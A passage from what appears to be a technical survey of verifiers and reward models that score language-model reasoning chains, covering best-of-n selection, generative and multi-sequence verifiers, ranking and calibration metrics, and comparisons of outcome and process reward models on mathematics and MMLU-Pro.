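Here σ is the sigmoid function, V(y) is the probability that the verifier assigns to the text of the chain, and G(y) is the probability that a fixed copy of the model from before this training assigns to the same text. The constant β controls how far the verifier can move from that copy. Training raises the probability of correct chains relative to incorrect ones. After training, V(y) is used as the score, so it ranks chains but does not estimate the probability that a chain is correct.

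The evidence that training on pairs works better than training on single labels is mixed. Hosseini and colleagues found that their DPO verifier beat a 2021-style one trained on the same data with LLaMA2, an open model from Meta. On GSM8K, the 2021-style verifier could not make effective use of more than four candidate chains. Both verifiers used LoRA adapters, which train a small set of added weights and leave the rest of the model fixed, and full training might have changed the result. Zhang and colleagues, whose team shared two members with V-STaR, later got less favorable results for DPO. Their simplest generative verifier outperformed a DPO verifier but only matched or slightly outperformed a discriminative one.

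V-STaR also collects its training chains over three rounds, whereas the 2021 recipe samples them all from one generator. Hosseini and colleagues sampled 16 chains per problem in each round and retrained the generator on its correct chains between rounds. The improved generators made subtler mistakes for the verifier to learn from. The resulting system beat one that drew all 48 chains per problem in a single round, but its generator was also better, so the gain cannot be attributed entirely to the verifier's training data.

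### Verifiers that write out a check

A discriminative verifier scores a chain in a single pass, without writing out any reasoning of its own. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which this fails. Tim cancels a $60 cable package. He replaces it with Netflix for $10 a month and a bundle of Hulu and Disney Plus, which normally cost $10 each, at 20% off. The bundle costs $16, so he saves $34. A discriminative verifier gave a score of 0.999 to a chain that priced the bundle at $8 and concluded that he saves $42.

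A generative verifier, such as Zhang and colleagues' GenRM (short for generative reward model), produces its verdict as text. In the simplest version, the prompt contains the problem, the chain and the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and the score is the probability that the next token is "Yes". In the fuller version, the verifier first writes a step-by-step check of the chain, then answers the question. On the cable problem, the fuller version's check identified the missing "each", and the chain received a score of 0.0015.

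To train such a verifier, they needed written checks as well as labels. They produced the checks in three steps:

1. Prompt a model, here Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, to check each labelled chain step by step and end with a verdict.
2. Keep a check only if its verdict matches the chain's label.
3. Fine-tune the verifier to write the checks that remain, each followed by "Yes" or "No".

The filter in step 2 is weak because a guessed yes/no verdict is right half the time, so a check with bad reasoning can easily pass. Zhang and colleagues therefore showed Gemini a reference solution while it wrote the checks, which made errors easier to find. The verifier never saw the reference solution, in training or in use. Showing Gemini the solution significantly improved the verifier. So did training on several checks per chain, perhaps because the mistakes in different checks partly cancel out.

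A single check can still go wrong, so the system samples M checks c₁ to c_M for each chain and averages the results:

v(x, y) = (1/M) · Σᵢ P("Yes" | x, y, cᵢ)

Zhang and colleagues used 32 checks (M = 32) in most experiments, but two were enough to beat a single check generated by greedy decoding.

In 2024, their best GSM8K verifier raised Gemini 1.0 Pro's score on the benchmark from 73% to 93.4%. It was built on the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, Google's open model. They also took verifiers trained only on grade-school problems and tested them on harder mathematics from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

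| Test | One chain | Best-of-n, discriminative | Best-of-n, generative with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1 | 90.6 | 91.1 |
| High school mathematics | 52.2 | 74.8 | 76.1 |
| College mathematics | 47.6 | 53.0 | 56.1 |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9 | 50.0 | 53.5 |

The advantage over the discriminative verifier grows from 0.5 points on the easiest test to 3.5 on the hardest. This advantage must come mainly from the checks, since the version without them was about as good as a discriminative verifier. Training also mattered, because Gemini 1.0 Pro, prompted to judge chains without special training, did worse than the trained verifiers even though it was more capable and had written the checks they were trained on.

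Generating the checks takes a lot of computation. Zhang and colleagues report that on MATH, the generative verifier matched the discriminative verifier's best-of-32 accuracy with 6.4 times fewer chains, or five. At 32 checks per chain, those five chains required 160 written checks, while the discriminative verifier made 32 quick passes.

### Training verifiers by reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning teaches a verifier to imitate its training checks, including flawed ones that happened to reach the right verdict. In *Critique to Verify* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), human reviewers examined small samples of such checks after filtering and found inaccurate content in 20% to 23% of them. In reinforcement learning, the verifier writes its own checks instead of imitating given ones, and it receives a reward when its verdict matches the label.

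Reinforcement learning alone did not work for Yang and colleagues, because their untrained base model often just repeated the instructions or the chain when asked for a check. They first fine-tuned it on filtered checks, as in GenRM, and then switched to reinforcement learning. A chain's score is the share of 16 sampled checks that end in "True".

A verifier rewarded only for its verdicts is sensitive to the mix of labels in its training data. In one training set, about 75% of the chains were incorrect, so the verifier could earn 75% of the possible reward by rejecting every chain, and it soon learned to do so. Training on equal numbers of correct and incorrect chains solved the problem. A discriminative verifier trained on the imbalanced data would mostly just give lower scores and still rank the chains in the same order.

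Yang and colleagues tested the verifiers on five mathematics benchmarks, using the verifiers' scores to weight a vote among 16 chains. With a generator and verifier of 1.5 billion parameters each, accuracy was 55.7% with plain majority voting, 55.5% with the verifier after fine-tuning, and 58.2% after reinforcement learning. With 7 billion parameters each, accuracy was 61.8% with majority voting, 62.2% after fine-tuning, and 63.0% after reinforcement learning. The smaller verifier beat majority voting only after reinforcement learning, which added less than a point at the larger size.

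### Generator and verifier in one model

Reinforcement learning is now also the usual way to train generators, and it produces a large supply of chains that already have answer-match labels. Sareen, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Putting the Value Back in RL*, used these chains to train the same model as a verifier. The combined objective is

J = J_RL + λ · J_verify

J_RL rewards chains that reach the right answer. J_verify rewards a high probability of "Yes" after correct chains and "No" after incorrect ones, without written checks. The constant λ balances the two. This setup needs no second model in memory and no extra chains.

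Cobbe and colleagues kept the generator and verifier separate but thought that combining them should be possible. Sareen and colleagues found that success depends on how the combined model outputs its verdict. When they added a separate scoring output to the generator, trained with cross-entropy or squared error, the model became poor at both solving and verifying. Expressing the verdict as an ordinary "Yes" or "No" token worked much better, and the verifier was about as accurate as a separate one trained on the same chains.

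The results also depended on the training algorithm. With GRPO, a widely used method, raising λ increased the accuracy of the model's verdicts from about 50%, which is chance, to about 80%, but its accuracy at solving problems fell from about 54% to 35%. With leave-one-out PPO, verdict accuracy improved by a similar amount, and solving accuracy was highest at λ = 1, where the model was already a good verifier.

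Other studies also found that solving and verifying can help each other up to a point. Zhang and colleagues improved their generative verifiers by training them to write correct solutions as well, but too much of this training made the verifiers worse. In V-STaR, the DPO verifier lost its ability to solve problems after a few training updates, even as it got better at choosing among chains.

### Reading all the chains together

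All the verifiers described so far score each chain separately, so they miss the evidence that majority voting uses. In *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (March 2026) present a design that scores each chain using the whole pool.

Their verifier takes the generator's hidden states for the final-answer tokens of every chain, rather than the chains' text, and passes them through a single transformer layer. A hidden state is a long list of numbers that represents a token and also reflects the text before it. Part of the layer compares each answer with all the others, part works only within one chain, and part compares chains that reached equivalent answers. The verifier also receives the share of chains that agree with each answer. It is trained with cross-entropy on labels that mark whether each chain's answer matches the reference answer.

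In the last step, the system averages the logits of all chains with equivalent answers, so those chains get the same score. It can therefore choose between answers, but it cannot rank a soundly reasoned chain above one that reached the same answer by luck.

Kim and colleagues generated chains with a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. With 64 chains per problem on the AMC 12, an American high school contest, the multi-sequence verifier reached 58.7% accuracy, compared with 55.2% for the best verifier that scored chains separately, a 7-billion-parameter PRM. When they trained the same design on one chain at a time, it did no better than a probe (a tiny network that takes the hidden state of the last answer token as input), so the gain must come from comparing chains. The gain appeared consistently only with 16 or more chains.

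The training set was small, with 64 chains for each of 224 problems. Doubling the number of problems did not help the probe, whereas the 2021 finding was that verifiers need many problems. The difference is probably because the probe is a small addition to a generator that has already done most of the processing. However, the method needs access to the generator's hidden states, which companies that sell access to closed models do not normally provide.

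### Ranking right chains above wrong ones

The commonest measure of a verifier's ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct chain gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(s₊ > s₋) + ½ · P(s₊ = s₋)

Here s₊ is the score of the correct chain and s₋ is the score of the incorrect one. A perfect ranking gives an AUROC of 1, and random scores give 0.5.

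In the bike example, the two correct chains score 0.90 and 0.60, and the three incorrect chains score 0.95, 0.30 and 0.20. The correct chain scores higher in four of the six pairs of a correct and an incorrect chain, so the AUROC is 0.67. That is well above chance, but best-of-5 still returns the wrong answer, because AUROC counts every pair equally and best-of-n depends only on which chain scores highest.

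A bigger issue arises when researchers pool chains from different problems. Suppose an easy problem has nine correct chains out of ten, and the verifier gives all ten a score of 0.9. A hard problem has one correct chain out of ten, and the verifier gives all ten a score of 0.1. Within each problem, every chain has the same score, so the verifier can't help choose among them and its AUROC is 0.5. Pooling the 20 chains gives 100 pairs of a correct and an incorrect chain. The correct chain scores higher in 81 pairs, the same in 18 and lower in 1, so the pooled AUROC is 0.90. It is high only because the verifier scores chains from the easy problem above chains from the hard one.

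Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, measured how much pooling attempts across tasks inflates AUROC on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults that AI agents try to fix. The data had 22 attempts by one agent at each of 492 tasks, and a language model scored every attempt. The pooled AUROC was 0.79, but within a single task it was 0.75. A task's average score had a correlation of 0.59 with the share of attempts that succeeded, so the scores partly reflected how easy the task was. The inflation is modest here but should be larger on a benchmark that mixes very easy and very hard problems.

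Pooling can also reverse a comparison between two methods. On Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems, Kim and colleagues report a pooled AUROC of 0.899 for their multi-sequence verifier with four chains per problem. The probe's scores, summed for each answer and rescaled to total 1 within each problem, had a pooled AUROC of 0.825. But the probe chose the right answer slightly more often, on 29.1% of problems against 28.9%. The rescaling removes information about how hard each problem is, which lowers the pooled AUROC but does not harm the choice of answer.

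### Calibration

A verifier is calibrated if its scores match the actual success rates, so that about 70% of the chains with scores near 0.7 are correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) measures departures from this. Researchers sort the m scores into bins, often ten, and compute

ECE = Σⱼ (mⱼ / m) · |accuracyⱼ − average scoreⱼ|

where mⱼ is the number of chains in bin j. Another common measure is the Brier score, the average of (s − y)², which also rewards scores that are far from the average when they are right.

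A verifier can be perfectly calibrated and still be unable to choose among a problem's chains. This happens in the example with the easy and the hard problem, where 90% of the chains scored 0.9 and 10% of those scored 0.1 are correct. On AIME problems, the multi-sequence verifier roughly halved the probe's Brier score, a much larger change than its gains in selection accuracy. Agreement among 64 chains is a good indicator of how hard a problem is, and using it lowers the Brier score whether or not selection improves.

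Calibrated scores help a system decide whether to answer at all. Yang and colleagues gave 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. If the chance of being right is q, answering earns 2q − 1 points on average, so declining is better whenever q is below 0.5. Making this decision requires an estimate of q, which a ranking does not provide.

A verifier's calibration needs to be tested separately on the chains that best-of-n selects. Taking the highest of many scores favors chains whose scores are too high by chance, so a verifier that is calibrated over all chains can be overconfident about the selected ones. Kim and colleagues ran this test on the selected answers and found that reading the chains together also improved calibration on these answers, even with only four chains.

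### Measuring the choice itself

The most direct test of a verifier is how often the chain it selects is correct. The result depends heavily on which problems are included. Suppose that, of 100 problems, 60 have only correct chains, 20 have only wrong ones and 20 have both. A verifier that selects a correct chain on 15 of the mixed problems scores 75% overall, and one that does so on 10 scores 70%. On the mixed problems alone, they score 75% and 50%.

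Reporting accuracy on the mixed problems, as Korman did for inverse reasoning models, therefore shows differences between verifiers more clearly. The right baseline is the accuracy of a random choice, which equals the average share of correct chains on those problems and may be far from 50%. The set of mixed problems also changes with the generator and the number of chains, so figures from different studies are hard to compare.

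Estimating best-of-k accuracy from a single draw of k chains per problem is noisy. Hosseini and colleagues give a formula that averages over every possible draw. Sample N chains, more than k, and sort them from the highest score to the lowest. Let αᵢ be 1 if the chain in position i is correct and 0 if not, counting from i = 0. Then

best-of-k = Σᵢ C(N − i − 1, k − 1) · αᵢ / C(N, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The formula counts the draws in which the chain in position i is selected, which happens only if the other k − 1 chains all come from the N − i − 1 chains below it. It assumes that no two scores are equal.

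In the bike example, the chains ranked from highest score to lowest are wrong, correct, correct, wrong, wrong. For k = 2, a correct chain has the higher score in 5 of the 10 possible pairs, 3 for the first correct chain and 2 for the second, so the estimate is 0.5. The estimates for k = 1, 3, 4 and 5 are 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 and 0. They fall after k = 2 because a larger draw is more likely to include the overrated wrong chain. A single best-of-5 test would have shown only the 0 for k = 5.

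### Chains from another generator

Developers train a verifier on chains from particular generators, and they replace generators often. If verifiers rely on coarse heuristics, as the 2021 study suggested they may, they could incorrectly score chains from a new generator whose output follows different patterns.

The verifier and the generator can come from different model families. Zhang and colleagues used Gemma verifiers to judge chains by Gemini 1.0 Pro. But the training chains also came from Gemini, so the verifiers were not tested on a new style.

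Sareen and colleagues tested a verifier on chains from a different model than the one it had learned from. It had learned from the chains of a model undergoing reinforcement learning, and they applied it to chains from the original base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The base model was much weaker, solving 34.1% of problems with one chain, compared with 58.6% for the trained model. Weighting votes by the verifier's scores still beat majority voting by 5%. This is encouraging, but the test was fairly mild because the stronger model had been trained directly from the base model.

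Iyengar compared how 19 reward models scored answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on MATH-500. With a fixed score threshold, 16 of the 19 passed the larger model's wrong answers more often than the smaller model's. Iyengar then set a separate threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed. The difference disappeared, with only 9 of the 19 passing the larger model's wrong answers more often. The reward models had given the larger model's answers higher scores whether they were right or wrong.

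Such a uniform shift does not affect best-of-n when all the chains come from one generator, because their order stays the same. It does affect any rule with a fixed threshold, such as declining to answer when the best score is below 0.5, so the threshold has to be reset on newly labelled chains whenever the generator changes. In a pool that mixes chains from both models, the shift might also let a wrong chain from the large model outrank a correct one from the small model.

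## Whole-chain labels compared with step-by-step labels

An outcome reward model (ORM) is a verifier trained on one label per chain, usually an answer-match label. A process reward model (PRM) is trained on step-level labels, which mark each step as correct or incorrect. Step-level labels carry more information but cost much more to collect. Whether they are worth the cost depends on whether a verifier trained only on final answers evaluates the reasoning at all, and whether it selects worse chains than a PRM does.

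### From step scores to a chain score

A PRM outputs a score after every step. Its training labels usually mark a step as correct only if everything up to that point is correct, so the first mistake and all later steps are labeled incorrect. Best-of-n needs a single score per chain, and researchers use four main rules to get one from the step scores: take the lowest (minimum), multiply them (product), average them, or use only the final one (last).

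The rules can rank the same chains differently, as these invented scores show.

| Chain | Minimum | Product | Average | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 steps, all scored 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 12 steps, all scored 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 12 steps, the fifth scored 0.30 and the rest 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that all earlier steps are, the product of the scores is the probability that the whole chain is correct. But the product penalizes long chains, and here it ranks the short chain first. The one doubtful step in the third chain barely lowers the average, and the last score doesn't reflect it at all.

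The choice of rule has made little difference in practice. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared the four rules on MMLU-Pro with 16 chains per question. Averaged over five generators, accuracy was 65.4% with the minimum, 65.2% with the product, 64.5% with the last score and 64.1% with the average.

### DeepMind's comparison on grade-school problems

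*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) was the first thorough comparison of whole-chain and step-by-step labels. The team fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K's human-written solutions, then sampled 96 chains from it for each test problem at a temperature of 1.0.

They trained their ORM on 96 chains for each of 7,118 training problems, about 680,000 in all, each labeled by whether its final answer matched the reference answer. For the PRM, human annotators saw the problem, a reference solution and a chain, and marked the first major mistake, defined as a step that stated something incorrect or that the chain would have to undo to reach the right answer. After the team discarded unreliable annotations and ambiguous problems, 1,560 chains with 9,856 step labels remained. Because this set was small,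 they started the PRM from the ORM's weights. The comparison therefore measures what a small number of step labels adds to an ORM.

With either verifier, the system chose the answer with the highest total score and returned the best-scoring chain for that answer. For each method, human raters then checked the reasoning in 200 chains that reached the right answer.

| Selection method | Wrong final answer | Flawed reasoning among right-answer chains | Range across raters |
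|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 22.3% | 11.4% | 4.8–18.0% |
| ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% | 0.6–8.3% |
| PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% | 0.5–6.5% |

The lower end of each range counts only flaws that both raters found, and the upper end counts flaws that either rater found. The ranges are wide, as expected given how often people disagree about whether a chain is valid. The difference between 4.4% and 3.5% is about two chains in 200, which is too small to show that the PRM is better.

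The drop from 11.4% to 4.4% is more informative. Both figures cover only chains with the right answer, so a verifier that only recognized right answers could not have produced the drop. Majority voting picks a random chain among those that reach the most common answer, whereas the ORM tended to pick one with sound reasoning.

Uesato and colleagues also compared the ORM's step-by-step predictions with both kinds of label on 913 steps from 162 chains. The predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the answer-match labels used to train the ORM only 77% of the time. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because partway through a chain the answer-match label depends on steps that the verifier has not yet received. But the results were similar for the final step alone. The team suspected that an ORM can learn to recognize correct steps more easily than it can work out the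 answer itself.

They warned that this might not hold outside mathematics, where bad reasoning may lead to a good outcome more often. The result also depends on the generator. They trained another generator by reinforcement learning, rewarding only right final answers and using no human-written solutions beyond five examples in its prompt. With an ORM choosing among its chains, 16.6% of final answers were wrong, not much worse than before, but 12.4% of the right-answer chains had flawed reasoning. One of this generator's chains correctly finds that a man uses 6 face masks a day, then states that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplies 6 by 2 to get the right total for two days. An answer-match label marks this chain as correct, and an ORM trained on many like it is less likely to learn to reject them.

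### How often right answers hide flawed reasoning

Estimates of how often right-answer chains contain errors vary widely. Lee and colleagues examined ProcessBench, a collection of mathematics chains in which people marked the errors, and found that 15.3% of all the chains contain an error but still end in the right answer. If half the chains had right answers, that would be about 31% of the right-answer chains, compared with 11.4% in the DeepMind study. ProcessBench includes olympiad problems, which are much harder than GSM8K.

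By contrast, *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that the answer and the reasoning extremely rarely mismatched on MATH-500, for every model tested. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the solutions by comparing them with reference solutions. The paper attributes the result to mathematics problems having so many possible answers that invalid reasoning seldom reaches the right one.

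Much of the disagreement may come from different definitions of an error, especially whether a slip that the chain later corrects counts as one. The generators and problems also differ. Neither estimate is a good guide for multiple-choice questions, where a lucky guess is much more likely.

### The advantage of step labels on harder mathematics

About six months after the DeepMind study, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI found a clear advantage for PRMs in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). They used a stronger model (GPT-4), a harder benchmark (MATH) and far more human feedback. Their annotators labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 chains to create the PRM800K dataset. The PRM learned only from steps up to the first mistake, and it scored each chain by multiplying the step scores.

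"Let's Verify Step by Step" compares a process reward model (PRM), trained on step-by-step labels, with an outcome reward model (ORM), trained on whole-chain labels. On 500 problems with 1,860 chains each, the PRM selected a correct chain for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for the ORM and 69.6% for majority voting. The PRM's lead grew with the number of chains. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 chains each, the PRM scored 72.9%, the ORM 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%.

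However, the two verifiers had different training data. The ORM learned from about ten times as many chains, sampled at random. The PRM learned mostly from chains that reached wrong answers but that an earlier PRM had rated highly, which makes each label more informative. In a separate experiment, Lightman and colleagues estimated that choosing chains this way makes step labels 2.6 times as data-efficient.

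To remove this difference, they trained smaller verifiers on identical chains and used the large PRM in place of human annotators. One group of verifiers was trained on the PRM's step labels, a second on a single PRM label per chain, which amounts to a chain-validity label, and a third on answer-match labels. When the verifiers chose among 500 chains, those trained on step labels did best at every training-set size, and those trained on chain-validity labels did noticeably better than those trained on answer-match labels.

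This result separates two weaknesses of answer-match labels. They reward chains that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning and, like any chain-level label, they don't show where a wrong chain went wrong. Chain-validity labels and step-level labels both indicate whether every step is correct. Step-level labels add information only for faulty chains, where they also give the position of the first mistake. Without an answer key, a labeler has to find a mistake to know that a chain is wrong, so the two kinds of label then take about the same effort.

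PRMs also outperformed ORMs in a more recent mathematics experiment. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, trained an ORM and a PRM from the same base models on the same chains, with automatically generated step labels. With 128 chains per problem on MATH-500, the PRM scored 54.6% and the ORM 49.2% when Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was the base model. With Llama-3.1-8B, they scored 47.6% and 45.6%, respectively.

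### Fourteen subjects

Nearly all this evidence comes from mathematics, and Lee and colleagues tested whether the findings hold in other domains. They trained discriminative and generative versions of both an ORM and a PRM from the same base models. The generative ORM works like GenRM and gives one verdict on the whole chain. The generative PRM judges each step, stops at the first mistake it finds, and then states whether the solution is correct.

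They began with mathematics, training the verifiers on PRM800K and selecting among 16 chains on GSM8K and MATH. The discriminative PRM beat the discriminative ORM, which did worse than majority voting when the base model had 1.5 billion parameters. Both generative verifiers beat the discriminative ones, and the generative ORM was slightly ahead of the generative PRM. For the ORMs, the team counted a chain as correct only if human annotators had approved every step. The discriminative ORM's loss therefore cannot be explained by training chains that were labeled correct because they reached the right answer through faulty reasoning.

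The main experiment used MMLU-Pro, whose 14 subjects include law, health, history and engineering. The training set had about 84,000 chains for 5,750 questions. This time the ORMs were trained on answer-match labels. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which was given the correct answers, labelled the steps for the PRMs. The table shows the percentage of 2,063 test questions answered correctly with 16 chains per question.

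| Generator | One chain | Majority voting | Discriminative ORM | Discriminative PRM | Generative ORM | Generative PRM | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 40.4 | 48.4 | 61.1 | 60.3 | 65.3 | 59.7 | 83.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.3 | 57.5 | 64.9 | 64.9 | 70.0 | 64.3 | 85.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.4 | 55.0 | 61.9 | 61.3 | 64.6 | 62.2 | 73.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.0 | 62.5 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 70.1 | 67.4 | 84.2 |
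| Llama-3.1-70B | 65.9 | 72.0 | 72.2 | 72.6 | 76.0 | 73.8 | 90.2 |

For discriminative verifiers, the kind of label hardly mattered, with the ORM averaging 65.6% and the PRM 65.4%. The generative ORM did best with every generator and averaged 69.2%. It also led on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. On medical and law exams, it beat the generative PRM with one generator and matched it with another.

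Lee and colleagues call the generative PRM uncompetitive, which is fair compared with the generative ORM. But with 16 chains it averages 65.5%, almost the same as the discriminative PRM, and with two chains it was about a point behind. Its main weakness is that it writes long checks and gains almost nothing from them.

### Errors that accumulate over long chains

One proposed explanation is that a PRM has more chances to make a mistake on a longer chain. Suppose a PRM wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps, independently of one another. It then accepts every step of a correct 5-step chain with probability 0.90, and every step of a correct 50-step chain with probability 0.36.

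Lee and colleagues turn this idea into theorems. Let uₜ be the true probability that step t is correct given that all earlier steps are, and let ûₜ be the PRM's estimate. The error at step t is log ûₜ − log uₜ. The theorem for discriminative PRMs assumes the following:

- If the last step of a chain is correct, so are all the earlier ones.
- The chain score is the product of the step scores, so the logarithmic errors add up.
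- The random part of the step errors has an average variance of at least σ².
- Errors more than k steps apart are uncorrelated. Closer errors can partly cancel, but their covariance is never below −ρ, and σ² is greater than 2kρ.

For a chain of T steps, it follows that

expected squared log-error ≥ (σ² − 2kρ) · T

The proof expands the variance of a sum. The T step variances contribute at least σ²T. At most kT pairs of steps are close enough to be correlated, and each pair lowers the total by at most 2ρ. For a generative PRM, random differences between sampled checks add variance τ² per step, so the bound becomes (σ² + τ² − 2kρ) · T.

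Suppose σ is 0.1 and the errors are independent. For 4 steps, the typical error in the logarithm is then at least 0.2, which puts the score off by a factor of about 1.2. For 100 steps, the typical error is at least 1, which puts the score off by a factor of about 2.7.

For ORMs, the corresponding theorem gives an upper limit on the error that does not depend on T. But it assumes that the variance of an ORM's error stays below a fixed constant however long the chain is. The theorem does not explain why a single score should be as reliable for a 100-step chain as for a 4-step chain.

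The other assumptions also fit the experiments loosely. The discriminative PRMs used the minimum, not the product. The assumption about the last step rules out chains that make a mistake and recover, although the team also uses such chains in its explanation. A large error in the score does not always change the ranking, because an error that affects all of a problem's chains equally leaves their order the same.

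Measurements on MMLU-Pro give the idea some support, since PRMs lost more accuracy than ORMs as chains got longer. Across the 14 subjects, the correlation between average chain length and improvement over majority voting was −0.61 for the generative PRM, −0.06 for the discriminative PRM, 0.32 for the discriminative ORM and 0.40 for the generative ORM. With so few subjects, a correlation must exceed about 0.53 in magnitude to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and only the generative PRM's does.

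### Chains that recover from a mistake

PRMs have trouble with chains that contain a mistake and later correct it, because their training labels treat everything after the first mistake as incorrect. Lee and colleagues tested the verifiers on what they call "aha" chains, the 15.3% of ProcessBench chains that contain an error but end in the right answer, and PRMs did particularly badly. With a larger base model, the ORMs improved but the PRMs got worse, possibly because larger PRMs follow the assumption in their training labels more closely.

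The test favors lenient verifiers. It uses the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, but every chain in this group has the right answer and so counts as correct. Any verifier that accepts at least one chain therefore has perfect precision, and one that accepted every chain would score 100%. The ORMs may have done better partly because they were more lenient.

The group also mixes chains that corrected their mistake with chains that didn't and reached the right answer by luck. Rejecting the latter is right if the user needs sound reasoning. The labels alone can't explain the difference, because the ORMs in this experiment were also trained on labels that mark any chain with a faulty step as incorrect. The ORMs may have benefited from scoring each chain as a whole.

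Results with a recent reasoning model suggest that the problem affects selection too. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested verifiers on MATH-500 with chains from several generators. One was a version of Qwen3-8B trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a model that often re-checks its own steps. A single chain from this generator was correct 51.6% of the time. Selecting among its chains with a PRM trained on human step labels lowered accuracy to 46.0%, while using a verifier trained only on outcome labels raised it to 62.4%. Missed recoveries are a plausible cause of the drop, but PRMs can avoid it, since one trained on much more step-level data reached 61.0%.

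### A test with swapped steps

An ORM could score well on "aha" chains just by recognizing the right final answer. To test this, Lee and colleagues kept the last step of each chain and replaced all the earlier steps with those from other chains. A verifier that relied only on the answer would score these chains as before. The F1 scores of both ORMs fell considerably, and fell further with the 7-billion-parameter base model than with the 1.5-billion-parameter one.

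The test shows that an ORM's score depends on the intermediate steps, but not that the ORM checks whether those steps follow logically. Steps taken from a different problem would contain the wrong names and numbers, which a verifier could detect without checking any logic. Changing one number in an otherwise intact chain would be a harder test. The lower F1 score is a failure only if chains are judged by their final answers. The altered chains still end in the right answer, but their reasoning no longer supports it, so a verifier that judges whether the reasoning is valid should reject them.

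The DeepMind result is stronger evidence that ORMs evaluate reasoning, because the ORM selected among complete, natural chains with the same final answer and people then examined its selections. However, the result covers only grade-school mathematics.

### Noisy step labels

PRM800K shows that people can label reasoning steps in mathematics on a large scale. In law or medicine, annotators need expert knowledge, so researchers have mostly turned to automatic labels.

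One way to label steps is to ask a language model to find the first bad one. For the MMLU-Pro data, the instructions counted a step as bad if it was incorrect, irrelevant, led nowhere or was merely hard to verify, so a correct but poorly explained step could be labeled bad. When Lee and colleagues replaced about 60% of the step labels with new ones from Gemini 2.0 Flash, the discriminative PRM's accuracy with 16 chains rose from 65.6% to 66.6%. The discriminative ORM scored 65.4% in the same set of runs. Poor step labels therefore partly explain the tie between the two on MMLU-Pro.

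They also randomly flipped some of the human labels in PRM800K. The discriminative PRM was highly sensitive to this noise, and the generative PRM was much less so. Uesato and colleagues saw a similar problem in 2022. When they replaced human step labels with labels from a simple rule that matched intermediate results as text, the error rate was 15.9%, higher than the ORM's 14.8%.

Another common method, the rollout, samples several continuations from a step and labels the step with the share that reach the right answer. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, object that this measures what happens after the step, not whether the step is correct. A strong generator may recover from a wrong step, which then gets a high label. On a hard problem, a correct step may get a low label because most continuations go wrong later.

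Rollouts also take a lot of computation. Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, instead compute how much a step changes the probability that a model assigns to the right answer A and to several wrong answers Ã:

r = log [P(A | q, s) / P(A | q)] − average over Ã of log [P(Ã | q, s) / P(Ã | q)]

Here q is the problem and s is the step. If a step doubles the probability of the right answer and halves that of each wrong one, r is log 2 + log 2, or about 1.39. Compared with eight rollouts per step, this method cut labelling time by 84% and the number of generated tokens by 98%. PRMs trained on its labels were also more accurate. Like rollouts, though, it measures progress toward the answer, not whether the step is correct.

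### Training checks lost to filtering

Generative PRMs also lose more of their training data when checks are filtered to keep only those whose verdicts match the labels. A generative ORM's check has to match only one label, while a generative PRM's check has to match the label of every step up to the first mistake. If each step verdict matches with probability 0.9, a check of a 4-step chain with no mistakes passes the filter with probability 0.66, and a check of a 15-step chain with no mistakes passes with probability 0.21.

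On MMLU-Pro, the surviving share was 51.1% for the generative ORM and 28.0% for the generative PRM. In engineering, where chains are long, it was 13.5% for the PRM. Lee and colleagues measured the effect on chain length with the Wasserstein distance. Here, that is the average number of steps by which chain lengths in the training data would have to change to match the test data. The distance was 0.5 steps for the generative ORM and 3.1 for the generative PRM. Subjects with a larger distance tended to show smaller gains from the generative PRM, with a correlation of −0.63.

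Relaxing the filter raised the surviving share to 45.5% and cut the distance by about a third, but accuracy with 16 chains rose only from 64.3% to 64.8%. The missing long chains therefore explain only part of the generative PRM's poor performance, unless the remaining distance caused most of the damage.

### Verifiers that learn from both kinds of label

Unlike a single chain score, step scores can show a reader where a solution went wrong, and a system can use them to steer a chain while the generator is still writing it. PRMs can also help with selection outside mathematics. In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026), a PRM that used the minimum rule to choose among eight chains beat majority voting on average across a set of logic and language-inference tasks, but it remained far below perfect selection. Several methods from 2026 try to keep these benefits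 with fewer step labels or none.

Jia and colleagues train a step scorer from answer-match labels alone. Their model estimates, after each step t, the probability pₜ that the chain so far contains an error. The obvious way to get a chain-level prediction is to take the highest pₜ, since one error makes the whole chain faulty. This failed in practice. The model gave useful predictions only after the last step, where it had seen the entire chain, and a constant value everywhere else. In other words, it had turned into an ORM. Their solution is a weighted sum that gives more weight to higher error probabilities:

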